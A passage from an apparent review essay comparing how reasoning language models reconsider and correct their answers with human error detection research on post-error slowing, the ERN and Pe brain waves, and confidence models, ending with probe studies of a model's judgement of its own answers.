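After this training, review raised the model's accuracy by 4.4 points instead of lowering it by 11.2, and the share of answers it changed from right to wrong fell from 15.8% to 1.4%. These figures imply that 14.4 of the 15.6 points of improvement came from keeping right answers and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong ones. The model still became better at choosing which answers to change. But it reviewed its work only after being told there might be an error, so SCoRe didn't train it to notice errors unprompted.

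*Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) describes a later method that trains models to backtrack within a trace. The model marks each step as correct or wrong and can name an earlier step to return to. The evaluation counts a return as "perfect" only if it goes to the last correct step before the reasoning went wrong, so it measures where the model returns separately from whether it decides to go back.

### What changes after a first answer

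*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measured how often reasoning models change their answers. The researchers collected 3,427 traces from each of eight models, ranging from 7 billion to 685 billion parameters, on five sets of mathematics problems. Another language model marked every line that contained a candidate answer, and the researchers counted only the text after the first candidate as reflection. People checked 426 of the marked answers and judged 94% correctly identified.

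More than 90% of reflections were confirmatory, meaning the model arrived at the same answer again, right or wrong. Corrective reflections, which replaced a wrong answer with a right one, usually made up less than 2%. Depending on the model, the text after the first candidate answer took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, the opposite of what one would expect if doubt prompted reflection.

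The 2% figure is the gain across all answers, including the many that were right the first time, so it is not the share of wrong answers that the model corrected. If a model's first answers are right 80% of the time, a gain of 2 points means a net correction of one wrong answer in ten.

Kang and colleagues then tested what models learn from traces with a lot of reflection. They cut traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B after one to six candidate answers and had the original model finish each one. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on the finished traces, using the same number of tokens for each cutoff. When the traces came from Qwen3-8B, models trained on traces with six candidates scored 4.05 points higher than those trained on traces with one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of that gain and reflection for only 0.3.

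Training on reflective traces can make a model more accurate without making it much better at correcting its answers. Kang and colleagues suggest that such traces show several ways to reach the same solution. Every trace in this comparison reached a correct answer, even those cut off after the first candidate answer, so the training gave the model little practice in correcting a wrong one.

The study also misses corrections made before the first candidate answer. If a model miscalculates, writes "Wait", and fixes the sum before giving its first answer, Kang and colleagues count that answer as correct on the first try.

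These early corrections may be the more common kind. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, looked for traces in which a model took a wrong path at any point, corrected it and reached the right answer. Four reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters each produced 622 to 755 such traces. Six models without reasoning training each produced 10 to 44, out of 4,800. If the reasoning models also wrote 4,800 traces each, they corrected themselves successfully in 13% to 16% of them. These figures aren't directly comparable with Kang and colleagues' results, because the problems differed and another language model, GPT-5, identified the corrections. They do suggest that looking only at final answers would miss most self-correction.

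### Accuracy after a change of course

The most negative results come from d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*. They trained three small models with GRPO, one with 1.5 billion parameters and two with 7 to 8 billion, and collected more than a million traces during training. The tasks were mathematics, cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides vehicles around a grid to free one of them. GPT-4o judged whether each trace contained a reasoning shift, which required both a cue such as "wait" and a real change of plan.

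Shifts appeared in 6.3% of traces. Overall, traces with a shift were correct 6.6% of the time, compared with 29.0% for traces without one. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the only model tested on all three tasks, accuracy was 2.57% with a shift and 16.44% without.

The pooled comparison for Qwen2.5-1.5B is misleading. The model almost never solved the sliding-block puzzle, which accounts for about 83% of the traces with a shift but only about 41% of those without one. In the pooled data, traces with a shift would therefore look much less accurate even if shifts had no effect on any task. The table separates the tasks, and its last column controls for problem difficulty by comparing attempts at the same problem.

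| Task | Traces with a shift | Accuracy with a shift | Accuracy without a shift | Difference within problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosswords | 1.2% | 20.1% | 9.6% | +3.3 points, not significant |
| Mathematics | 2.6% | 14.4% | 32.7% | −8.3 points |
| Sliding blocks | 14.3% | 0.0% | Under 0.1% | −0.03 points |

In mathematics, more than half of the raw gap disappeared when responses to the same problem were compared, so shifts were more common on problems the model found hard. The same was true of the two larger models, which d'Aliberti and Ribeiro tested only on mathematics. The gap shrank from 37.9 points to 8.3 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 17.6 to 5.3 for Llama 3.1 8B.

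The crossword results are harder to interpret because d'Aliberti and Ribeiro report conflicting figures, apparently for the same 83,200 traces. Traces with a shift have a raw advantage of 10.5 points in one analysis and a disadvantage of 6.2 points in another. The results at each sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, combine to give the positive figure. Traces with a shift had an advantage of 28 points at the lowest temperature and a disadvantage of 4.5 points at the highest.

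Some of that advantage may come from copying. The crossword prompt included a worked example for the clue "Shoe liner at home on fish", which tries a wrong approach, re-evaluates and arrives at INSOLE. The same clue was in the test. In one successful "aha moment" that d'Aliberti and Ribeiro reproduce, the model repeats the example's reversal almost word for word. The test had 130 clues, with 640 attempts at each, and only about 200 crossword traces had both a shift and a correct answer, so this one clue could account for many of them.

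Even the comparison between attempts at the same problem doesn't show that changing course harms accuracy. A model has more reason to change course when an attempt is already going badly, so those attempts could be less accurate on average even if changing course did no harm.

The method also misses many possible corrections. The prompt limited mathematics answers to 750 tokens, which left little room to reconsider. The instructions for human annotators excluded minor arithmetic fixes, so a correction like the one in the lemonade problem might not count. GPT-4o agreed well with the majority of human annotators, but the comparison covered only 20 examples, and the annotators agreed with one another only moderately. Kou and colleagues found that labels from language-model judges can show the opposite trends from human labels.

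### Why forced reconsideration can still help

d'Aliberti and Ribeiro also had the models try every problem again after a cue such as "Wait, something is not right, we need to reconsider." Because every attempt received the cue, a difference in accuracy couldn't arise from the model reconsidering only when it was already in trouble. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%.

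In total, 50,574 wrong answers became right and 23,500 right answers became wrong. About two-thirds of the 320,000 first answers were wrong, so the recovery rate and the harm rate were both about 23%. Accuracy rose because the model started with about twice as many wrong answers as right ones, so it didn't need to be good at telling them apart to improve.

The gain was largest when the model had been most uncertain. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro measured uncertainty as entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. In the most uncertain fifth of attempts, accuracy rose by 15.4 points, compared with 5.8 points in the rest. The uncertain attempts also had more room to improve, since only 19.7% of them were right at first, compared with 35.9% of the others.

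The second pass also gave the model another chance to work through the problem, and d'Aliberti and Ribeiro didn't test a second pass without the cue. In smaller tests of the other two models, accuracy rose from 55.1% to 61.1% for Qwen2.5-7B but fell from 44.2% to 40.0% for Llama 3.1 8B, so forced reconsideration doesn't always help, even in small models.

### Written doubt as information

Kim and colleagues view "wait" more favourably. They argue that ordinary models usually fail by drifting away from the right answer without an obvious contradiction, so nothing triggers a correction. In their view, writing down doubt, as a model does with "wait", can prompt a check even when the model hasn't detected an error. They call this epistemic verbalization.

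Kim and colleagues tested the idea by cutting off failed traces from two Qwen3 base models at different points and letting the models continue, with or without a phrase such as "Wait, is that correct?" The phrase gave no hint of where the error was, but adding it corrected around 15% of the failed traces. Near the end of a trace, continuing without it almost never helped. Adding "Wait" also led to many more corrections in Tsui's experiments. But Kim and colleagues used only failed traces, so they did not measure how often the phrase would have made a correct trace go wrong.

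Suppressing expressions of doubt lowered accuracy in two experiments. In the first, researchers prevented two reasoning models from writing nine words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check". Accuracy fell by around 10%, although the models sometimes expressed doubt in other words. In the second, researchers fine-tuned models on 800 of their own correct traces, written under an instruction not to express doubt. The score of a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition with only 30 problems, fell from 80.0% to 43.3%, or from 24 correct answers to 13. The instruction may have removed useful checking along with the expressions of doubt.

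Kim and colleagues support their reading with a mathematical argument. Let H₀ be the model's initial uncertainty about the answer, measured as entropy, and η a lower level that it should reach. Suppose that, until then, the model expresses doubt with a probability of at least ρ at each step, and that each expression of doubt reduces uncertainty by at least δ. Then:

expected number of steps to reach η ≤ (H₀ − η) ÷ (ρ × δ)

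If a model must reduce its uncertainty by 2 bits, each expression of doubt removes at least 0.1 bits, and at least one step in 50 expresses doubt, the model needs at most 1,000 steps on average. Occasional doubt is therefore enough to achieve this reduction, whether or not an error has appeared.

The result depends heavily on assuming that every expression of doubt is informative. A model can become certain of a wrong answer, so falling uncertainty doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Kim and colleagues also claim that doubt has no effect on later text unless the model writes it down. That is too strong, because a language model can use activations from earlier tokens when it computes later ones. In the duck-egg problem, the model corrected the sum in its final answer without expressing any doubt.

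Kim and colleagues also examined corrections that reasoning models began when no error was visible. On average, only 24.4% of these came when the reasoning was on a wrong path, and the rest questioned correct reasoning. Kim and colleagues argue that a noisy signal is still useful if nothing else would reveal the error. But whether 24.4% shows any ability to detect errors depends on how often the reasoning was wrong. If a quarter of the paths were wrong, corrections begun at random would do equally well.

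Kou and colleagues ran a fairer test by giving models two versions of the same partial solution, one correct and one with a planted arithmetic error. They counted how often the models wrote "wait", "hmm", "actually" or a similar expression in the next two sentences. They then calculated sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c) from the hit and false-alarm rates. In OLMo-3, reinforcement learning increased sensitivity but also made the model more likely to write these words when there was no error. The words therefore carried some information about errors, but they became more frequent partly because the criterion changed.

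Models also respond to expressions of doubt that they didn't produce themselves. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) describes experiments that inserted such expressions into models' reasoning. Depending on the condition, the share of continuations containing words of reconsideration ranged from 3.8% to 46.7% in a Qwen model and from 17.3% to 92.3% in a Llama model. A manual check of 100 of these word matches found that 94 were genuine reconsideration. Yet the models didn't reliably monitor their own reasoning as they wrote it, so acting on a doubt is evidently easier for them than producing one at the right moment. *The Value Axis* (2026) looks for the origin of such moments of doubt in the model's activations.

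Human-sounding language is weaker evidence. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) found that reasoning models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output wrote "I" instead of "we" more often than their ordinary counterparts, and took this to suggest greater self-awareness. But the models could have picked up the pronoun from their training traces, just as most of Kou and colleagues' models picked up "wait", so its use doesn't show that they treat an error as their own.

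### Larger and newer models

Most of these results come from small and medium-sized open models solving mathematics problems. The largest model in Kang and colleagues' study was a 685-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 from May 2025, and its reflections also mostly confirmed the answer it had already reached. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro also checked the original DeepSeek-R1 but found only two or three shifts in each set of 500 traces. Their judge saw at most the first 4,096 characters of a trace, so it could easily have missed later shifts. Neither study covers the strongest models of late 2026, which may correct themselves much more or much less often.

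The evidence on more recent models consists mostly of word counts. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026), which also counts phrases like "wait", warns that these counts are a surface measure and not a tally of real revisions. Kou and colleagues found that Qwen3.8-27B, a 2026 model, wrote "wait" 0.91 times per thousand tokens and solved 96.4% of MATH-500. An older 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output wrote it 3.25 times per thousand tokens and solved 89.5%. The newer model may make fewer mistakes that need correcting, or it may correct them without writing "wait".

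## How people detect their own errors: behaviour and brain recordings

The closest human counterpart of intrinsic self-correction appears in experiments by the psychologist Patrick Rabbitt in the 1960s. Rabbitt (1966) gave people a continuous series of signals, each requiring one of four responses, or one of ten in two other versions of the task. People corrected wrong responses 100 to 150 milliseconds faster than they made equivalent correct responses elsewhere in the series.

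In another four-choice task, Rabbitt found that people corrected their errors accurately even though nothing indicated that they had made one. Somon, Campagne and colleagues (2017) report in *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision* that external cues also didn't change how quickly people corrected errors in a ten-choice task.

Rabbitt also compared two ways of reacting to an error. People either made the response they should have made, or made the same response to every error. Corrections were faster and more accurate than this common response, even though a correction requires knowing the right answer and the common response requires only detecting the error. Rabbitt inferred that people can correct an error because they already know which response they should have made.

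*Metacognition in human decision-making* (Yeung and Summerfield, 2012) describes Rabbitt's explanation of how people can know the right response and still make the wrong one. Rabbitt compares a decision to a committee vote. A person in a hurry acts on the early votes, and if those were misleading, the later ones reveal the mistake. This explains why people detect fewer errors when the signal appears only briefly, since they then have less evidence to use after responding. They also detect fewer when the next signal follows quickly.

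Correcting an error and reporting it are partly separate abilities, as Pinet and Nozari's typists showed. According to Yeung and Summerfield, a correction can follow within 10 to 20 milliseconds of the error, and people sometimes correct errors even when told not to. Reports are slower and voluntary, and they suffer more from distraction and ageing. The keypress measurements in Foerster (2022) suggest that the body reacts even sooner, starting to cancel a wrong keypress within its first 100 milliseconds, before the finger reaches its peak force.

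Claude 3 Haiku showed a similar split in Li's experiment, probably because it solved the problems again. A person who corrects a keypress within 20 milliseconds has no time to start again, so the right response must already have been under way.

### Slowing down after an error

In Rabbitt's experiments, the first correct response after a correction was slower than usual, an effect psychologists call post-error slowing. Perri, Berchicci and colleagues measured it in *How the brain prevents a second error in a perceptual decision-making task* (2016), using a go/no-go task, in which people press a button for some patterns and hold back for others. Average response time rose from 408 milliseconds before an error to 445 afterwards. People wrongly pressed the button on 11.1% of no-go trials that followed a correct trial, but on only 4.0% of those that followed an error.

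Perri and colleagues list three explanations for why people slow down after an error, and not all of them involve caution. People may take more deliberate control of the task, they may inhibit their movements more strongly, or the error may distract them because it is rare. If the last explanation is right, people should also slow down after a rare correct response, and some studies have found that they do. The fall in errors doesn't show which explanation is right, because slowing down for any reason gives people more time to tell the patterns apart.

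Slowing after an error also depends on having extra time to respond. In *Post-error action control is neurobehaviorally modulated under conditions of constant speeded response*, Soshi, Ando and colleagues (2015) told 22 people to respond to each picture within the 250 milliseconds it was shown. Their responses didn't slow immediately after an error, and the size of the brain waves that followed the error didn't predict how much they slowed later.

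### The flanker task and the averaged EEG

Most recordings of those brain waves use the flanker task. In the version that Seow, Benoit and colleagues (2020) describe in *A dimensional investigation of error-related negativity (ERN) and self-reported psychiatric symptoms*, a row of five arrows appears for 200 milliseconds. Participants have 1,050 milliseconds to press one key if the middle arrow points left or another if it points right. On a third of the 480 trials, the outer arrows point the same way as the middle one. On the rest, they point the opposite way, which tends to prompt the wrong response. Participants who got more than 90% right in the first half were told to respond faster so that they would make enough errors to study. Yeung and Summerfield note that error rates on the conflicting trials can exceed 20% with only modest time pressure.

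While people do the task, electrodes on the scalp record the EEG, the small voltages that brain activity produces there. The brain's response to a single error is hard to see because unrelated brain activity is larger. Researchers therefore cut out a segment around each wrong keypress, line the segments up at the moment of the press, and average them. Activity with no fixed timing relative to the press tends to cancel out. If it is random, averaging divides its size by the square root of the number of segments, so nine segments reduce it to a third.

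Seow and colleagues used segments that ran from 400 milliseconds before the press to 500 after it. They set the average voltage between 400 and 200 milliseconds before the press as zero. They then found the lowest point between 20 milliseconds before the press and 120 after it. The participant's ERN was the average voltage within 40 milliseconds of that point. Every participant had at least nine usable errors, and six are enough for a reliable measurement.

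The ERN is strongest on the midline of the scalp, a little in front of the crown, and typically peaks about 80 milliseconds after the press. The Pe is strongest slightly behind the crown. Somon and colleagues place the most likely source of the ERN in the posterior medial frontal cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, particularly in a zone that includes part of the anterior cingulate cortex. Scalp voltages alone can't pinpoint a source, but brain scans and recordings from electrodes inside the brain point to the same region. The source of the Pe is less certain. Some studies place it further forward in the cingulate cortex, while its resemblance to a wave that follows other important events suggests a wide network of frontal and parietal areas.

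Correct responses also produce a negative wave after the keypress, with the same timing and nearly the same location as the ERN, but smaller. The wave's size therefore distinguishes errors from correct responses, and its presence alone doesn't prove that an error occurred.

The ERN can begin with the first muscle activity of the wrong response, before the person could have felt or seen the movement. Nieuwenhuis, Ridderinkhof and colleagues (2001), in *Error-related brain potentials are differentially related to awareness of response errors*, take this as a sign that the monitoring system uses information from inside the brain, such as a copy of the command to the muscles. Dahm and Rieger's typists, who said they had felt a finger go wrong, could have been using slower information from the finger itself.

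### Errors that people don't notice

In the flanker task, people usually know when they have pressed the wrong key, which makes it hard to tell whether the ERN depends on awareness. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues therefore studied eye movements, where people often miss their own errors. Fifteen students looked at the centre of a screen until a circle flashed to one side, and then had to look to the opposite side. The flash tends to pull the eyes towards it. One second after the flash, a cross showed where the students should have been looking, and they pressed the space bar if they thought their eyes had first gone the wrong way.

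| | Correct | Noticed error | Unnoticed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of trials | 79.9% | 7.4% | 11.2% |
| Size of first eye movement | 9.8° | 8.7° | 7.8° |
| Time until correction | – | 314 ms | 200 ms |
| ERN | – | Clear | Clear, no reliable difference |
| Pe | – | Large | Much smaller |
| Response time on the next correct trial | – | 349 ms | 321 ms |

In a study by Nieuwenhuis and colleagues, students corrected about 97% of all their errors, including most of those they later failed to report. Noticed and unnoticed errors produced an error-related negativity (ERN) of about the same size, but the error positivity (Pe) was much larger for noticed errors. The students slowed down only after errors they had noticed. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues concluded that two monitoring processes follow an error, and that only the later one, which produces the Pe, is associated with awareness.

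Later work supports the claim about the Pe. Dhar, Wiersema and Pourtois (2011), in *Cascade of Neural Events Leading from Error Commission to Subsequent Awareness*, found a Pe after noticed errors in a go/no-go task but none after unnoticed ones. *Event-Related Potentials for Post-Error and Post-Conflict Slowing* (2014) links the Pe, but not the ERN, to slowing. Yeung and Summerfield describe an experiment in which people judged brightness under time pressure and then said whether they had been right. Payments encouraged them to report errors either freely or cautiously. The size of the Pe tracked their readiness to call a response wrong. This would be expected if the Pe reflected a graded sense of having erred and people reported an error when that sense passed a criterion.

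The claim that the ERN does not depend on awareness is more doubtful. *Error awareness and the insula* (2013) describes later studies, including one with the same kind of eye-movement task, in which the ERN was smaller after errors that people were less likely to notice. A study of 15 people that found no difference could also have missed a modest one. *Is there any electrophysiological evidence for subliminal error processing?* (2013) discusses this possibility, with some reservations, and cites a reanalysis of brain scans from 56 people that found more activity in the anterior cingulate after noticed errors than after unnoticed ones, although one of the original studies had not.

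Unnoticed errors were also smaller, and the students corrected them sooner, which may have left little to notice. In *Error Awareness and Salience Processing in the Oddball Task* (2012), people corrected 93.1% of the errors they didn't notice but only 63.5% of those they did.

The measure of awareness is also a problem. Klein, Ullsperger and Danielmeier (2013) point out in *Assessing error awareness without relying on introspective judgment?* that every such study relies on people's own reports. A student who was briefly aware of a wrong eye movement but had forgotten it by the time the cross appeared would count as unaware.

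People can also be aware of an error without producing an ERN. In *Error Awareness Can Occur in the Absence of an Error-Related Negativity*, Dumsky, Maier and colleagues (2025) used a flanker task with letters and three keys, and told participants that the key for the outer letters was always wrong. On a third of the trials, a meaningless pattern replaced the middle letter. Participants who pressed the key for the outer letters on these trials could know that they had made an error without knowing which of the other two keys was right. Most participants could report these errors, and in those who could, the errors produced a Pe but no ERN.

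The eye-movement and masked-letter experiments show that detecting an error and repairing it are separate steps in people. The students repaired errors they couldn't report, while Dumsky and colleagues' participants reported errors that they could have corrected only by guessing.

### Theories of the ERN

The oldest theory holds that the ERN reflects a mismatch between a person's response and the correct one. In this account, the brain keeps a copy of the command it sent to the muscles, works out the correct response by continuing to process the stimulus, and compares the two. A larger discrepancy should then produce a larger ERN, and a poor view of the stimulus should produce a smaller one because the brain is less sure what the correct response was. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues cite several studies that found each effect, though one early study didn't find the first. They also describe an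 experiment with faint letters in which people who misread a letter, and so believed that their correct response was wrong, produced a large ERN. The theory has more difficulty explaining the smaller wave after ordinary correct responses, because there should be no mismatch.

In conflict monitoring theory, developed by Matthew Botvinick, Nick Yeung and their colleagues, the brain can detect errors from conflict between responses, without comparing its response with a correct one. Conflict arises whenever competing responses are active at the same time, as Dumsky explains in *Unraveling Early Error Processing*. After an error in the flanker task, the wrong response is still active when further processing of the middle arrow activates the right one. The ERN should therefore begin at about the same time as the correction, and be larger when the correction is fast or likely. Yeung and Summerfield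 report evidence for all these predictions. The theory can also explain the wave after correct responses, since the wrong response may be partly active then too.

But these findings don't rule out the mismatch theory, because a person who quickly works out the right response will both correct the error quickly and produce a clear mismatch. In one version of the conflict theory, people become aware of an error when enough conflict has built up. That can't be the only way they become aware of errors if Dumsky and colleagues are right that people can report errors without an ERN.

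Clay Holroyd and Michael Coles proposed that the ERN is a learning signal. Some neurons that release dopamine become less active when events turn out worse than expected, and in this theory the drop in dopamine reaches the anterior cingulate and produces the ERN. The signal should occur as soon as a person has grounds to expect a bad outcome. People who are still learning which key goes with a picture need feedback to discover an error, but once they know the rule they can tell from the keypress. Holroyd and Coles found that the negative wave moved from the feedback to the response as people learned. Somon and colleagues object that the theory doesn't explain the wave after correct responses. They also mention a study in which the size of people's ERN wasn't correlated with the size of their response to bad feedback, although the two were measured in different tasks.

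Dumsky and colleagues point out that mismatch, conflict and learning-signal theories all require the brain to represent the correct response in some form. The missing ERN when the middle letter was invisible is therefore consistent with all of them, so it can't be used to choose between them.

Other researchers propose that the ERN reflects how much an error matters to the person who makes it. If so, the same wrong keypress should produce a larger wave when more is at stake. Van Noordt and Segalowitz describe studies in which the ERN grew when errors cost more money or when participants received insulting rather than encouraging feedback. The feedback study tested only 28 women, however, and a study of 69 men and women found that changing people's mood had little effect. Higher stakes may also make people look more carefully at the stimulus, which would increase the ERN under the mismatch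 theory too. The significance account is still the most relevant to conscience, and it has encouraged research on errors that harm others and on psychopathy and obsessive-compulsive disorder.

### How an agent can disagree with its own choice

*Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* (Fleming and Daw, 2017) offers an explanation of how an agent can judge its choice to be wrong after choosing what looked best. In its second-order model, the signal that evaluates a choice is partly independent of the signal that produced it.

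Suppose the true state, d, is either +1 or −1, with equal probability. For example, d could represent whether a cloud of dots is drifting right or left. The agent receives an action signal, A, and an evaluation signal, E. Each equals d plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the noise in the two signals has a correlation of 0.5. The agent chooses +1 if A is above zero and −1 otherwise. When it evaluates the choice, it knows E and what it chose but no longer has direct access to A.

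Now suppose that the agent chose +1 and that E is −1. It can work out its confidence in three steps:

1. **What the evaluation signal implies.** A reading of −1 is e⁻², or 0.135, times as likely if the true state is +1 as if it is −1.
2. **What the choice implies.** Given E, the action signal has an expected value of d + 0.5 × (E − d) and a variance of 1 − 0.5², or 0.75. If d is +1, the expected value is 0, so the chance of choosing +1 is 0.5. If d is −1, the expected value is −1, and the chance of choosing +1 is only 0.124.
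3. **The two together.** The weight for +1 is 0.135 × 0.5 = 0.068, and the weight for −1 is 1 × 0.124 = 0.124.

confidence in the choice = 0.068 ÷ (0.068 + 0.124) ≈ 0.35

Because this is below one half, the agent concludes that it probably made an error.

The agent's choice of +1 is evidence for +1. From the evaluation signal alone, the agent would give +1 a probability of 0.12. The choice raises this to 0.35, because the action signal must have favoured +1. For the same reason, a slightly negative evaluation signal isn't enough to make the agent doubt its choice. With these numbers, its confidence drops below one half only when E falls below about −0.6.

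If an agent uses the same signal, A, to make a choice and to evaluate it, it can never conclude that it erred. The probability that the true state is +1 is 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻²ᴬ). The agent chooses +1 only when A is above zero, which is when this probability is above one half. By symmetry, the same holds when it chooses −1. A weak signal can leave the agent's confidence close to one half, but it can never make the agent favour the option it rejected.

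Two equally noisy signals with a correlation of 1 act as a single signal. In Fleming and Daw's simulations, the agent detected the most errors when the evaluation signal was precise, and detection disappeared as the correlation approached 1. An evaluator that shares all the errors of the original decision cannot detect them, however accurate it is. Researchers have since applied the same model to language models.

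The model also predicts that people should be better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones if they rate their confidence after choosing, because they can then use the choice as evidence. Fleming and Daw found support for this in an experiment by Siedlecka and colleagues, in which people judged whether a word was the solution to an anagram. Their confidence distinguished right from wrong answers better when they rated it after deciding than before. But rating confidence later also gives people longer to think, which could produce the same result.

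An agent can also discover an error by taking extra time, even with only one stream of evidence. Suppose its first reading is +0.3, so it chooses +1 with a confidence of 0.65. A second reading, independent and equally noisy, is −1.3. The total is now −1, and the agent's confidence in its original choice falls to 0.12. This is a numerical example of Rabbitt's committee. Unlike in the second-order model, the agent still has all the evidence on which it acted, so it learns nothing new from knowing its own choice.

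Yeung and Summerfield describe an experiment by Resulaj and colleagues in which participants moved a handle towards one of two targets to show which way a cloud of dots was drifting. The dots disappeared when the hand began to move. Some participants still changed direction on the way, more often from the wrong target to the correct one than the reverse. They had seen no new dots, so they must have continued to process what they had already seen. Evidence processed after a choice tends to favour the correct answer, so it tends to contradict an error and mostly confirms a correct response.

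Neither route requires the agent to treat the choice as its own. Fleming and Daw first explain the second-order model with two people, one who makes a choice and another who rates the chance that it was right. They then apply the same calculation to a single person. Of the six steps, the model explains detection but not ownership.

### Slips and mistakes

Nearly all the brain recordings concern slips, in which a person knows what to do but does something else. For example, someone who presses the left key for a right-pointing arrow can usually see the error a moment later. A mistake, in the narrower sense, is the correct execution of a wrong plan. People who believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia and press the key for Sydney have done what they intended, so comparing their intended and actual responses would reveal no error. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues cite an experiment by Dehaene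 and colleagues in which an ERN followed slips but not mistakes of this kind.

Many important errors in language models are closer to mistakes than to slips. A model that misunderstands a problem and then calculates correctly is like the person who presses the key for Sydney. The lemonade sum and the trivial errors that Tsui planted are closer to slips.

People are also less sure of their errors when a task is hard than when it is hurried. Yeung and Summerfield observe that in difficult perceptual tasks people's confidence varies, but they are rarely certain that they were wrong, even with plenty of time. They also doubt that findings from single keypresses will extend to longer activities such as cycling along a winding road, where people make hundreds of small, overlapping adjustments and there is no clear point at which deciding stops and evaluation begins. Reasoning is hard to study with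 brain recordings for the same reason. Researchers can average the EEG around a keypress, but not around a false assumption that someone made at no particular moment while working on a proof.

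## Error signals inside language models: probes and interventions

Language models are easier to study than brains because researchers can record every activation at every token and change any of them to see what happens. This lets them look for the signal that Fleming and Daw's second-order model requires, one that evaluates an answer and is partly independent of the signal that chose it. Kumaran and colleagues, who include Daw, looked for it in the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, an open Google model, using 7,227 trivia questions.

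The model first answered each question in a few words, without writing out any reasoning, and rated its confidence by choosing one of ten phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain". It then read the question and its answer in a new prompt and output Y or N for whether the answer was correct. Finally, it read its own verdict and gave its current best answer. Because it had written no reasoning, the model couldn't improve by finding a faulty step.

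### What token probabilities can show

The software always picked the most probable token, which limits what the model's probabilities can reveal about its answer. Suppose the question is which city hosted the 1956 Summer Olympics, and the model gives Sydney a probability of 45%, Melbourne 40% and all other cities 15%. It answers Sydney. If it judges that answer by the same probabilities, Sydney still ranks above Melbourne, even though its probability is below one half. As with a single signal in Fleming and Daw's model, the probabilities can show doubt but can never favour an answer that the model rejected.

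This kind of doubt is still informative. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, gave models simple visual tasks, such as deciding which of two patches had the higher contrast, and measured how strongly each model favoured its answer over the alternative. In Qwen 2.5 7B, this preference grew with the difference between the patches when the answer was right, but shrank when it was wrong. An ideal observer with one noisy signal would show the same pattern, because noise rarely pushes the signal far onto the wrong side when the image is easy. In the trivia experiment, too, token probabilities (AUROC 0.76) separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as stated confidence did (0.74).

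Among wrong answers, token probabilities predicted the model's own verdict (Y or N) no better than chance (0.48), while stated confidence reached 0.74. How strongly the model had favoured a wrong answer when choosing it therefore doesn't explain why it later accepted or rejected that answer.

### How often the model rejects its own answer

Gemma endorsed 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. Here a "yes" means that the model called its answer correct, so the rounded rates give:

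d′ = z(0.98) − z(0.68) = 2.054 − 0.468 ≈ 1.59

c = −½(2.054 + 0.468) ≈ −1.26

Kumaran and colleagues report 1.67 and −1.34. Rounding probably explains most of the difference, because z rises steeply near 100%. If the model had endorsed 98.4% of its right answers, for example, d′ would be 1.68. Either way, the model has a real ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones and a strong bias towards calling its answers right.

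The model's accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2% on the second attempt. Of its 1,764 wrong answers, it rejected 540 and then changed 528 of those. It also changed about 27% of the wrong answers it had just endorsed with a Y, and these made up more than a third of the 856 wrong answers it changed. The final question asked again for the correct answer, which may have suggested to the model that it had made a mistake.

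About a third of these changes produced a right answer. Rejecting an answer made the model far more likely to try again but had little effect on that share.

### The state after the answer

The activations at each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. In the verification prompt, the instruction to verify came after the model's answer and a line break, so the activations at the line break couldn't depend on the instruction.

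Kumaran and colleagues trained linear probes on these activations to predict whether the model would output Y or N. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.986, compared with 0.908 for a combination of token probabilities, stated confidence and whether the answer was correct. Among wrong answers only, the probes scored 0.958 and the combination 0.715. The verdict was largely settled before the model reached the request for one, so the request can't have created the judgement by hinting at an error.

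The 0.986 measures how well the probe predicts the model's verdict, not whether the answer was correct. The probe's score had a correlation of 0.91 with the strength of the verdict but only 0.46 with correctness. The researchers recorded the activations while the model read its answer back in a new prompt, so the result doesn't show that the same state was present when the model wrote the answer.

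In an earlier paper, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) examined what this state contains by replacing the activations at the line break in one question with those from another. When a question that Gemma had answered confidently received activations from one it had answered with low confidence, its stated confidence fell, although the question and answer in the prompt hadn't changed. The opposite swap raised it. These shifts were larger than the disruption caused by swaps between questions with similar confidence.

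Interventions at the position from which the model picks the first token of its answer had no such effect on stated confidence. Token probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while activations at the line break explained 38%. The model's stated confidence is therefore not simply a report of its token probabilities.

It is less clear that the stored state estimates whether the answer is correct. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer questions and later decide whether to give each answer to a user or say "I don't know". In Gemma 4 31B, a probe on the activations just after the answer predicted this decision with an AUROC of 0.94, although the model had not yet been told about the choice. A similar probe for whether the answer was correct reached only 0.66. The two probes relied on almost unrelated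 directions in the activations.

Some gap is expected, because the decision depends only on the model, while correctness also depends on facts the model may lack. Kumaran therefore removed from stated confidence everything that token probabilities could explain. In the models without reasoning training, what remained still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). On this evidence, stated confidence partly reflects the model's readiness to stand by an answer, whether or not the answer is right.

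### Other people's wrong answers

Gemma was better at rejecting wrong answers that it hadn't produced. For 1,929 of the questions, GPT-4o wrote three wrong answers per question, and the prompt labeled each one "the candidate's answer".

| Wrong answer shown | Share the model endorsed | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 59% | 1.78 |
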